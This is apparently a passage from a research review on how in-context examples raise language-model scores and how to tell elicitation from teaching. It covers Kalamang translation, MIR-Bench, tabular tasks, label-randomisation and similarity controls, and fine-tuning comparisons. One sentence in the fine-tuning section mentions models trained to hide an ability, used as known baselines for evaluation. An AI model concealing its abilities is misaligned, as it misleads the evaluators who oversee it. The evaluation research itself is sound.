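Adding the book's explanations to its examples made no real difference to translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but most of that gain disappeared when Aycock and colleagues tidied the examples and labeled each part of a word with its meaning. The model scored 33.7 with those examples alone, less than a point below its score with the whole book, using under a quarter of the tokens.

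Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict a prompt's score well from the share of the test set's words that appeared in it. The explanations also contain Kalamang words, which would account for their doing much better alone than an empty prompt. This doesn't prove that the explanations contribute nothing else, because prompts that cover more words usually differ in other ways. The paper also reports no relationship between prompt length and score, but it tested this on only three prompts, far too few to find one. There is no sign in the results that Gemini 1.5 Flash could use the grammar for translation, though a newer model might.

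Gemini did more than look words up. A simple program that replaced each word with its closest match in the dictionary scored 18.9 when translating into Kalamang and 18.2 when translating into English, about ten points lower than Gemini with the word list. Gemini presumably used what it already knew about sentences and translation to put the new words together.

Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini either all 1,200 sentence pairs or, for each word to be translated, only the five pairs with the closest match. The short prompts scored 12 points higher than the long one for translation into Kalamang, and the two did equally well for translation into English. The long prompt included every pair in the short ones, so Gemini had the information it needed to translate into Kalamang but used it badly. Testing only the long prompt would have understated how well the model could translate into Kalamang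 with those sentences.

The last row of the table shows the largest gain from extra sentences. Adding 400 sentence pairs to the book's pairs and the word list raised the score for translation into English from 34.7 to 46.6. The added pairs came from the benchmark's own training set and may have resembled the test sentences more closely than the book's examples did, so the larger number of examples probably explains only part of the gain.

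Examples did much less for languages that Gemini already knew. Translating from Nepali into English, it scored 65.2 with no material and 64.9 with the examples from a Nepali grammar book. From Guarani, it scored 41.3 with no material and 41.8 with the examples, while the whole Guarani book lowered the score to 38.7. But Ademtew and Birbo, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, report gains from few to many examples in Amharic, both in translation and in judging whether a text is positive or negative. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers and a long written tradition, so these gains are in a language that models have met in training but handle poorly.

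### Working out a hidden rule

In MIR-Bench, the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function and must give the output for a new input. Yan and colleagues argue that some rules need many examples however good the learner is. Three points on a curve aren't enough to tell whether it is part of a circle or a parabola, let alone whether it has been cut off at some height, though three hundred might be enough for both. We can learn very little about the model from a low score with three examples on a task like this, because the examples don't determine the answer.

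The benchmark has 693 functions with ten test inputs each. Yan and colleagues gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 examples. OpenAI's o1-mini did best but stayed below 70%, and most models stopped improving by 256 examples.

They then picked out 300 functions on which many examples should help most. To avoid choosing functions just because five of the models happened to improve on them, they predicted the improvement from features such as difficulty and the length of the code, and chose the functions with the highest predictions. Their results for a second way of answering, discussed below, also list the difference from ordinary answers, which lets us calculate the accuracy of the ordinary answers in per cent:

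| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

These models gained three to five points as the number of examples rose from 16 to 64, but gained almost nothing or got worse from 64 to 256. The gains are small for problems chosen because many examples should help. At 1,024 examples, at most 1% of the prompts exceeded the context window, so the decline isn't due to missing text.

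These figures are hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, where Yan and colleagues write that most models, including GPT-4o, score below 40% on the full set of functions. Here GPT-4o scores above 50% on a subset they describe as challenging. The changes between columns are therefore safer to use than the absolute scores.

A flat curve could mean that the models ignored the later examples. To check, Yan and colleagues filled prompts of up to 2,048 examples by repeating the same 16. New examples gave better results than repeated ones, so most of the models did use some of the additional information. The advantage grew up to about 512 examples and then shrank. Repeating one example many times and including the other 15 once each worked about as well as repeating all 16 equally, even though the 15 should have been harder to find. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can find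 the relevant examples but get distracted when they have to combine too many. The claim about finding examples has better support, because the experiment doesn't measure distraction directly.

The second way of answering was to write a program that fits the examples and then run it on the new input. A program applies its rule without mistakes, so this should have raised scores substantially if the models had understood the rules but misapplied them. It made little difference for GPT-4o, lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by three to seven points, and raised Mistral Large 2's by three to ten. For most of the models, the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the rule. Requiring the models to reason in writing before answering generally lowered their scores, and the drop grew with the number of examples.

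Accuracy held up surprisingly well when some examples were wrong. With 64 examples, it fell only slightly when up to an eighth were wrong, and some models still did reasonably well when three-quarters were wrong. That would leave 16 correct examples, and the table shows that 16 were nearly as useful as 64. It may also help that many of the rules are familiar functions, which a model could identify from a few consistent examples.

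Claude 3.5 Haiku had one low score because it often mistook the final input for an incomplete example and refused to answer, not because it failed to learn. It refused less often when the prompt warned that some examples were wrong. Its score without the warning therefore understated what it could do, and a clearer prompt might have raised the score more than additional examples would.

CL-bench tasks also involve rules, but the model usually reads them instead of inferring them. The ten models tested were leading systems at the end of 2025 and have since been superseded. They solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks that involve finding laws in data or working within a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that induction is harder than applying stated rules. They may be right, but input length could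 also explain the lower scores, since these tasks had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens against 10,400 overall, and scores fell as inputs grew.

The scoring is very strict. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets them all. If a model met each criterion independently 92% of the time, it would pass about a quarter of such tasks:

$$0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$$

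Failures probably cluster in the same answers, so the models may have met fewer criteria than that. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting mistake. A score of 23.7% therefore doesn't mean the model failed to learn three-quarters of the material.

CL-bench also doesn't vary the number of examples, so it can't show how performance changes with shot count. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified the requirements of CL-bench's tasks and found that the material states 71.6% of them outright, while only 2.0% have to be inferred from examples. The benchmark mainly tests whether models can learn from documents, and a model that does well on it might still be poor at working out a rule from a thousand cases.

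### Tables, and what a classical learner shows

When a task has a hidden rule, it is often hard to say how much a perfect learner could have worked out from the examples. This is easier to estimate for tables of data, because statisticians have good methods for learning from them. A random forest, for instance, builds many decision trees, each a series of questions about the columns, and predicts the answer that most of the trees give. It uses no information except the rows it trains on.

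Dong and colleagues gave language models between 8 and 512 labelled rows and asked them to label new ones. The models had to infer the connection from the values alone. For comparison, they trained a random forest of 30 trees on the same number of rows from the same training data. Average accuracy over 32 datasets, in per cent, was:

| Method | 8 rows | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 59.1 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
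| TabICL | 57.4 | 68.6 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 57.0 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MachineLearningLM | 58.4 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 |

GPT-5 mini is about one point behind the random forest with eight rows and 15 points behind with 512. Here a few-shot test hides a weakness rather than understating the model's ability, because eight rows contain too little information for the better learner to show a large advantage.

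The difference is clearer in the individual datasets. The task in Splice is to classify short strings of DNA by the kind of boundary they contain, if any. Pendigits consists of handwritten digits recorded as pen positions. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent with 8 and with 512 rows. The nearest-neighbour method finds the eight most similar rows and takes a weighted vote of their labels.

| Dataset | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Qwen2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM |
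|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 46.1, 90.6 | 46.2, 67.2 | 41.1, 48.7 | 46.7, 53.0 |
| Pendigits | 32.6, 94.2 | 28.7, 93.6 | 10.7, 21.8 | 26.3, 86.1 |
| National longitudinal survey (two classes) | 72.7, 99.8 | 58.6, 64.3 | 60.6, 65.6 | 53.8, 80.7 |
| Hourly exchange rates, Australian and Canadian dollars | 50.1, 53.8 | 49.7, 51.0 | 50.1, 50.8 | 50.3, 52.1 |

On splice, Qwen's accuracy fluctuated between 39% and 49% as the number of rows grew. Always guessing the most common class would have done about as well, since about half the strings in the standard dataset belong to it. A random forest with no prior knowledge of DNA classified 91% of the strings correctly after training on 512 rows, so a lack of information in the rows doesn't explain Qwen's flat curve.

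In general, let $A^*(n)$ be the best accuracy that any method could reach from $n$ rows without outside knowledge. The random forest is one such method, so

$$A^*(n) - A_{\text{model}}(n) \geq A_{\text{forest}}(n) - A_{\text{model}}(n)$$

For Qwen on splice with 512 rows, the right-hand side is about 42 percentage points. That is the least that Qwen left unused.

The exchange-rate data show why the comparison is necessary. Qwen's curve is just as flat there, but the random forest hardly improves either, so there may have been almost nothing to learn. However, a poor result from a random forest doesn't prove that the rows are uninformative, because another method may learn more from them. On daily rates between the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc, the forest reached 52.6% with 512 rows, while TabICL, a network designed to learn from tables, reached 71.1%.

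TabICL also learns from rows in its input without changing its weights. Its 80.9% average shows that the language models' poor results aren't due to a limit of in-context learning itself. The rule in the survey data must be fairly simple, since the forest reached 98% after 64 rows, but Qwen was still at 66% after 512.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. The models had to label 50 new rows in one reply, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that larger batches cause more mistakes in following instructions, especially in small models, so Qwen might do better with one row at a time. The forest and the language models also learned from separate random samples of rows, though this should matter little on average. Without column names, the language models couldn't use their knowledge of medicine or finance, which would be a large part of their advantage in practice.

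Aycock and colleagues made a similar comparison for Kalamang. They asked Gemini to label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical function. With the book's examples, Gemini got 45.4% right, while a simple classifier based on how often each label occurred got 44.0%. The test had only 447 words, so this difference could easily be chance and is not good evidence that Gemini did better.

### How the curves compare with those on familiar tasks

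In these experiments, the curve is more often flatter on new tasks than on familiar ones, even though the model has more to learn. On the text classification tasks in Bertsch and colleagues' study, a version of Llama-2 gained 37 points on average between 10 and 1,000 examples. GPT-5 mini gained five points on tables between 8 and 512 rows, and the models in the MIR-Bench table gained no more than five after the sixteenth example. The studies used different models and tests, so the gains aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large.

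A likely reason is that on some tasks a single example can supply what the model is missing. On Banking77, a new example may show a label for the first time or closely resemble the customer's question. On Kalamang, a new sentence may contain a word that the model needs. The model can already use a label or a word once the prompt supplies it, so the score on both tasks depends on how much of the required material the prompt covers. However, a single example usually doesn't reveal a hidden rule, so the model has to combine many examples to find it.

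That can't be the whole explanation, because copying the labels of similar rows gives 93.6% on pendigits, yet Qwen reached only 21.8%. Language models have had far more practice judging whether sentences are alike than whether rows of numbers are. So the shape of the curve seems to depend on how familiar the kind of material is, even if the task is new.

Accuracy on new tasks, as on familiar ones, can fall at high example counts. Mistral Large lost 15 points between 64 and 1,024 examples on MIR-Bench, and had also declined with very long prompts in Zou and colleagues' classification tests. A flat stretch still needs cautious interpretation, because under Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law a low prior can delay a steep rise. The tabular results stop at 512 rows for most models, so they don't rule out a later rise, though the random forest did well without one.

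### Learning as a capability of its own

The sentences and word list in the prompt supplied most of what Gemini was missing, so the rise in its Kalamang score from 12.7 to 46.6 doesn't show that it already knew the language. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the prompt therefore isn't a reasonable test of whether the model can translate Kalamang.

But even before the prompt, the model had the ability to translate an unknown language with the help of 1,600 sentence pairs and a word list. Without that ability, the same sentences would have been useless to it, as the DNA strings were to Qwen. So the rise reveals a capability the model had, as long as we define that capability as translating with this material.

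MachineLearningLM provides the best evidence that a model's ability to learn from examples is separate from what it knows. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on about three million artificial tables, each with its own hidden connection between columns and labels. The resulting model scored 73.2% without examples on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, compared with 73.8% for the original Qwen. On the real tables with 512 rows, it scored 75.3%, compared with 60.1% for the original. The two models know about the same amount, but MachineLearningLM is much better at learning from rows of data, a difference that a test of knowledge would not have revealed.

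The limits of the improvement suggest what the training taught. MachineLearningLM scored only 53.0% with 512 rows on splice, a dataset of DNA strings, which Dong and colleagues say behave more like sequences of symbols than like natural language. It also did badly on tables with more than ten classes, which its training didn't include. This matches Goddard and colleagues' finding that small transformers learned new linear rules from a prompt after training on many others of the same family. The steady increase in accuracy with more rows that Dong and colleagues describe is true only on average. On one breast cancer dataset, accuracy fell from 95% with 256 rows to 72% with 512, while the random forest stayed at 97%.

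The models may well be recombining what they already know, succeeding only when a new task is built from familiar parts. The ability is still useful to someone who has the right material, but generalising from it is risky. Success with an invented legal system is weak evidence that the same model can find a pattern in laboratory measurements. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark with images, charts and documents, therefore separates three levels: finding evidence in the material, applying new information, and learning new knowledge from it. A model that overlooked a chart needs a different remedy from one that read the chart but couldn't learn from it.

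An evaluator can separate learning ability from elicitation by varying the material and its presentation one at a time. If presenting the same material differently raises the score, the new presentation has closed an elicitation gap. Aycock and colleagues did this by selecting sentences for each word. To measure learning, the evaluator can keep the presentation fixed and track the score as the amount of material grows. A classical learning algorithm can show how much there was to learn from that material.

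Neither curve sets an upper limit on what a person could achieve with the model. The language models in Dong and colleagues' comparison had to label the rows themselves. A model that can write and run code could train a random forest on the same 512 rows of splice data and get about nine out of ten labels right, without learning anything about DNA from its prompt.

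## Controlled tests of what the examples contribute

To find out why examples raise a score, researchers change one property of the examples, keep the others constant, and measure how much of the gain remains. They have given examples random labels, selected or removed the examples most similar to the test question, and stopped the model from relating distant examples to each other. On classification tasks with many labels, the results suggest that a long prompt helps mainly because it is more likely to contain a few examples similar to the question. But most of these tests also change something the researchers meant to keep constant, so some of the results are easy to misread.

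### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels in a prompt's examples hardly lowered a model's score, though they should lower it a lot if the model learns the task from its prompt. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the permitted set lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. So the examples seemed to help mostly by showing which answers were possible and what kind of text to expect.

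That result doesn't carry over to longer prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* repeats the test with every number of examples that fits in the context window and finds that random labels do more damage as the prompt gets longer. The damage was also greater in larger models, and only one of the models Min and colleagues tested had over 20 billion parameters. With the longest prompts, random labels lowered the log-probability that Llama-2 70B gave to the right answer by 0.80 on average on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The model typically gave the right answer less than half the probability it gave with correct labels. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the drop was only 0.04.

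If a gain from 10 to 1,000 examples survives random labels, the model can't have learned the connection between inputs and labels from the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain it. If the gain disappears, there are several possible reasons. The random labels may have misled the model about something it already knew, or the model may need correct labels to recognise a familiar task. For example, film reviews marked A and B could be sorted by sentiment or by whether the film is a comedy, and a model that can do both still needs correct pairs to tell which one the user wants. The Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues treats the pairs as evidence of which task is intended. A gain that depends on correct labels can therefore still come from eliciting an ability the model already had.

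Tests that corrupt the example answers are easiest to interpret when the model has no prior knowledge of the task and hardest when it writes free text. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer built for an artificial two-way classification task scored 78.3% normally and 49.6%, no better than guessing, with shuffled labels. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) finds that faulty example answers hurt text generation significantly, although earlier work had found classification fairly robust. Generation is probably more sensitive because a faulty summary is a bad example of what to write, while a random class label is still a permitted answer.

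### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative reviews positive. They gave the models 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the correct labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the swapped labels most of the time. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing.

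This shows that some models use the labels in their prompts even when those labels contradict what they learned in training. Failure to follow swapped labels is less informative, because a chat model that ignores them may still be able to learn from labels that don't contradict the ordinary meaning of the words. Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing, yet those versions were better than PaLM at learning labels with no meaning.

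Meaningless labels avoid this conflict. Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar". Pan and colleagues used numbers, letters and symbols, which they reassigned for every prompt because they had noticed that models associated even "0" with negative reviews. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did about as well with the meaningless labels as with the real ones. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long prompts, also replaces every label with a random number so that a model can't answer from the label's meaning alone.

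If the score rises with numbered labels, the model must be using the pairs, but, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, it may just be mapping the numbers back to concepts from its training. Numbering the labels causes another problem on Banking77. The meaning of a tag like `transaction_charged_twice` is nearly clear from its words, but the model can't infer what 41 means without examples, so it has to learn 77 separate assignments from the prompt. The score with numbered labels could therefore keep rising as many more examples are added, even if the model needed very little help with the real labels.

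A stricter test uses a distinction that the model can't have seen in training. The study that repeated the random-label test also asked models to identify which of two of its authors had written a private message. Llama-2 models did significantly better than chance and improved with more examples. They presumably already knew something about writing styles in general, but could only learn these two people's styles from the prompt.

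### Similar examples and random examples

Researchers can also change which examples the model sees, rather than their labels. Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with ones chosen for each test question by BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. On Banking77, the chosen examples beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500.

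With one example in the prompt, much of the advantage of a similar example over a random one comes from its label. There are 77 labels, so a random example usually has the wrong one, while the most similar query often has the right one. The advantage is also large with more examples. The original Llama-2, which had room for about 100 Banking77 examples, reached 93.2% with chosen examples and 56.4% with random ones. The version with the longest window reached only 88.0% with 1,750 random examples. So the model didn't need a large number of examples when they were well chosen.

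This suggests a simple explanation for the rising curve. Suppose that 20 of the roughly 10,000 training queries are so close to a given test question that the model can copy their label. A random prompt of $n$ examples contains at least one of them with a probability of about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^{20}$$

That is 2% for 10 examples, 18% for 100, 64% for 500 and 96% for 1,500. Accuracy would rise steadily over more than a thousand examples even though the model learned no general rule about customers' complaints.

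*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) adds evidence that models copy labels from the examples. When the examples were chosen for their similarity to the test input, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested. A model that relies on the nearest examples would perform worst when those examples have wrong labels.

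When a search formula chooses the examples, a high score is partly due to the search. If the closest training query has the same label as the test query 90% of the time, a program that copies that label scores 90% without any language model. An evaluator should report that program's score too, because the model's contribution is the difference between the two scores.

The benefit of choosing examples also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* compares four selection methods with random choice, using 64 examples, three models and 18 datasets. A method did significantly better than random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons. But 13 of the 18 datasets involve translation, summarisation or multiple-choice reasoning, where copying a similar example's answer helps little. On the five classification datasets, choosing varied examples helped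 significantly in 6 of 15 comparisons, and choosing similar ones in 3. With only three to ten runs per condition, the test could also have missed small differences.

The paper attributes the weak effect to random examples already covering most of the dataset. If texts are represented as points in a space, with similar texts close together, 64 random examples span more than 80% of the volume that the whole dataset spans. This is a reasonable measure of variety, but it doesn't show whether a prompt contains an example similar to the question. Banking77 has 77 labels, so 64 examples leave out at least 13 of them, even if they cover most of the space.

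### The sample learning ratio

Zou and colleagues approach the same question by removing examples. At each prompt length, they score the model once without the 10% of examples most similar to the test question, which gives $\text{Perf}_{\text{most}}$, and once without the 10% least similar, which gives $\text{Perf}_{\text{least}}$. The sample learning ratio is the average of the quotient over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

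$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{l} \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{least}}^{(l)}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{most}}^{(l)}}$$

For example, if a model is tested at only three lengths, it might score 42, 66 and 80 on a task without the least similar examples, and 40, 55 and 64 without the most similar ones. Dividing the first set of scores by the second gives 1.05, 1.20 and 1.25, which average to a ratio of about 1.17. A ratio near 1 means that removing the similar examples lowers the score about as much as removing the dissimilar ones.

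Across six models, the ratio was well above 1 for Banking77, CLINC150 and the version of TREC with 50 question types. The only reasoning task with a high ratio was naming a shape from the code that draws it. The ratio for DialogRE was more moderate, and the ratios for mathematics, summarisation and GPQA with explanations were close to 1. This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that, for worked solutions, the most similar examples were the least helpful.

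On tasks with many labels, though, removing similar examples can also remove the correct label from the prompt. If Banking77's labels are equally common, each accounts for about 1.3% of the examples, so removing the most similar 10% could delete every example of the correct intent, even from a prompt with thousands of examples. The score would then fall because the label was missing, whether or not the model relied on similar examples.

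Zou and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second version, in which they replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. They then divided the original score by the new one. Classification tasks still had the highest ratios, but scores fell less than when the examples were removed. So missing labels explain part of the original effect, but similar examples still matter when every label stays in the prompt. The pattern was the same when they measured similarity with a neural network instead of by shared words.

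They also tried keeping only the 10% of examples most similar to each question. On Banking77 and CLINC150, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well with these as with the whole prompt, and the two scores converged at 64,000 tokens. The other 90% contributed almost nothing to the answer to any one question, though the useful examples differed from question to question.

Ratios of low scores can be misleading. Scores of 4 and 2 give a ratio of 2, as do scores of 80 and 40, and short prompts on difficult tasks can easily produce scores this low. A report should therefore include the raw scores with the ratio.

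A ratio near 1 is also ambiguous. The model may be combining information from all the examples, as the name "all-sample learning" that Zou and colleagues give to such tasks implies, or it may hardly be using the examples at all. To tell these apart, they filled long prompts either with new examples or with repeats of the ones that fit in the first 1,000 tokens, and calculated

$$\text{Global Context Index} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{l} \left(1 - \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{duplicate}}^{(l)}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{unique}}^{(l)}}\right)$$

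over the six lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. If new examples help no more than repeats, the index is zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was positive for mathematics, summarisation and GPQA with explanations. It was about zero for GPQA without explanations, for a set of school science questions and for sorting words alphabetically. On those tasks, the model apparently got nothing from the extra examples, so calling them all-sample learning is misleading.

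Repeating examples keeps the length and format of the prompt the same, so a positive index shows that new content matters, unless the repeats confuse the model and lower its score. In that case, the index could be positive even if the new examples didn't help. An evaluator should therefore check that the repeated prompt does at least as well as the original short one.

The same caution applies to tests that swap in examples of a different task. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) ran such a test on a robot controller, using eight tasks held out from training. The controller succeeded 26.2% of the time with 20 demonstrations of the right task and 0.6% of the time with demonstrations of another task. Its success clearly depended on the content of the demonstrations. But the wrong demonstrations may have hurt its performance, so the 26-point difference doesn't measure how much the right ones helped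 compared with having none.

### Cutting the links between examples

Because attention lets each part of a prompt draw on the parts before it, a model's internal representation of the 500th example may reflect the 499 earlier ones. Bertsch and colleagues tested whether it has to. They divided 500 Banking77 examples into ten blocks of 50 and limited which earlier blocks each block could draw on. The test question could always draw on all 500 examples. The results for the version of Llama-2 with the longest window were:

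| What each block could draw on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All earlier examples | 80.0 |
| Only itself | 18.7 |
| Itself and the previous block | 51.2 |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2 |
| Itself, the first block and the previous block | 75.1 |
| Itself, the first block and the previous two blocks | 77.5 |

The first block matters because models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text, whatever its content, and perform badly when they can't. When the model could attend to that block and two neighbouring ones, it lost only 2.5 points, even though most of the links between distant examples were gone.

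Cutting the links between examples should have seriously reduced accuracy if the model had been building up a rule as it read, refining it with each example. Bertsch and colleagues also kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. Accuracy rose sharply as long as each block held at least about ten examples, even though no example could attend to more of the others than before. They conclude that the model mainly stores the examples and uses attention to look up the relevant ones when it reaches the question.

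Another of their tests shows that the models can do this kind of look-up. They put the test questions in the prompt with the correct labels, then asked the models the same questions. With 50 to 250 examples in the prompt, the Llama-2 models gave the right label about 98% of the time.

Look-up is probably the best explanation for Banking77, but the blocked attention doesn't rule out a rule based on all the examples. The question still draws on every example, and it could combine them at that point. Suppose that each input is a list of numbers $x_i$ and each label a number $y_i$. One step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data, starting from zero, predicts

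$$\hat{y}(x) = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a simple rule fitted to all the data, yet no example has to know about any other. Information could also pass from block to block as the text goes through the network's layers, since each block draws on two earlier ones that have already drawn on others. Five layers would be enough to link the first of ten blocks to the last, and this model has 32. Zou and colleagues add that the experiment covers only classification.

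Making some of the labels wrong could show whether a model copies the label of a single example or combines several. If it copied one, its accuracy would fall in proportion to the number of wrong labels. With 40% of them wrong, a score of 90% would drop to 54%. A model that took a vote among several examples would lose much less. *Learning to grok* (2024) reports that small four-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, coped well with about 40% wrong labels in long prompts, while two-layer ones did not. Yan and colleagues found that large models were similarly resistant to wrong labels when they had to work out hidden functions. On Banking77, the same test would show whether the model copies the label of the most similar example or weighs several.

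Sorting the Clinic-150 examples by label lowered Llama-2's accuracy by 25.7 points. This also complicates the look-up account, because every example was still in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues infer that a model must see an example near others with different labels to represent it well. This agrees with their finding that accuracy was near zero when blocks held fewer than ten examples.

Another possible cause is the position of the labels. Sorting puts many examples with the same label right before the question, and *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* found that models tend to favour the information closest to the question. An evaluator could test this by changing which label comes last. If the wrong answers shift towards that label, its position is the cause. Until someone runs this test, the 25.7-point difference is evidence that order matters,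 but the reason is unknown.

### Valid answers and right answers

Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B and found that the models kept giving fewer invalid labels after their accuracy had levelled off. The models were therefore still learning from the later examples which answers were permitted.

Suppose accuracy stays at 88% while the share of valid answers rises from 92% to 99%. Accuracy among the valid answers then falls from 95.7% to 88.9%, probably because the model used to give invalid labels on the hardest questions and now gives valid but wrong ones. An evaluator who looked only at valid answers would instead conclude that the examples had made the model worse at telling intents apart.

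Long and colleagues avoid this mistake by following each question from one prompt to the other. Their measure of discrimination, the ability to choose between valid labels, counts only questions that got a valid and properly formatted answer both times:

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of questions. They used it to compare prompts with and without examples, but it would work just as well for comparing prompts with 10 and 1,000 examples. If most of a gain comes from answers that used to be invalid, a list of labels might have produced the same gain. If most of it comes from discrimination, the examples helped the model choose between answers it was already giving.

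### Controls for calling a gain elicitation

To call a gain elicitation, an evaluator has to show that the model can reach the higher score without the answers that the extra examples contain. No single test can do this for every task, but several together can narrow it down:

| Control | Result that favours elicitation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt with a clear task description and all the labels | It closes the gap | If it fails, the description may be poor |
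| The few-shot examples repeated to the length of the full prompt | The gain survives | Repetition may lower the score |
| All the examples, labelled by the model itself | The gain survives | The inputs still show what the questions are like |
| All the examples, with random labels | The gain survives | Wrong labels may mislead the model |
| The most similar examples replaced by dissimilar ones with the same labels | The gain survives | The remaining examples can still teach a rule |
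| A program that copies the label of the most similar example | It scores far below the model | The model may have learned a better rule from the prompt |

When the labels have meaning, the most useful of these tests is to have the model label the examples itself. Chung and colleagues did much the same when they gave Qwen3-14B its own worked solutions, right or wrong. The evaluator has to keep the wrong labels, because removing them would put information from the correct answers back into the prompt.

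Suppose a model scores 60% with ten examples and 88% with a thousand. Listing all the labels in the ten-example prompt raises the score from 60% to 70%, and using a thousand examples that the model labelled itself raises it from 60% to 76%. At least 16 points of the 28-point gain are then elicitation, because the model reached 76% without being given any correct answers beyond the original ten. The 10 points from the label list and the 16 from the model's own labels shouldn't be added, since both gains may come from showing the model the same labels.

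The other 12 points depend on the correct labels, so they could come from teaching or from recognising a familiar task. If 9 of them disappear when the evaluator replaces the most similar examples with dissimilar ones that have the same labels, the model was probably using the answers to similar questions. The evaluator should count those 9 points as teaching and report the remaining 3 as unexplained.

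## Comparisons with fine-tuning and with models whose abilities are known

An evaluator with a thousand solved examples can put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. If fine-tuning gets a higher score from the same examples, the prompt may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had, or fine-tuning may have taught it a new one. Researchers can tell which more easily if they have trained the model to hide an ability, because they know what score it can reach.

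### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on their five classification datasets in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA, which takes less compute, freezes them and trains a small set of added ones. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never matched the best many-shot prompts, even with additional examples. Full fine-tuning usually gave the highest scores, but it needed far more examples than the context window could hold. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

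The comparison favoured fine-tuning, so prompting's advantage with few examples is probably real. The experimenters trained the model for 30 passes through the data, scored it on the test questions after each pass, and kept the best result. With 250 questions and an accuracy near 90%, picking the best of 30 independent results would add about four points by chance. The actual gain was probably smaller, because successive versions of one model share most of their mistakes, but it may account for part of full fine-tuning's lead with thousands of examples.

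The Clinic-150 result may have more to do with how the fine-tuned models produced their answers. Bertsch and colleagues replaced the usual next-word prediction with a classifier that had one output per label. They set each output's starting values from the first token of the label's name, which helped when there were few examples, but the classifier ignored the rest of the name. A prompted model is given the full label, such as "meal suggestion", and can use the meaning of all its words. A training set of 300 examples has only about two for each of the 151 labels. A model fine-tuned to write out the label might have done better.

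Once trained, a fine-tuned model also uses less compute per question than a prompted one, which has to attend to the whole set of examples every time. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the two score about the same. The difference in compute matters more to a company with millions of customers than to an evaluator with a few hundred test questions.

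### Learning an invented language

Other studies disagree about whether fine-tuning or prompting works better. Bertsch and colleagues cite a study by Mosbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 16 examples generally beat prompting with the same 16. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) blame much of the disagreement on uneven comparisons. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods. One that favoured prompting fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

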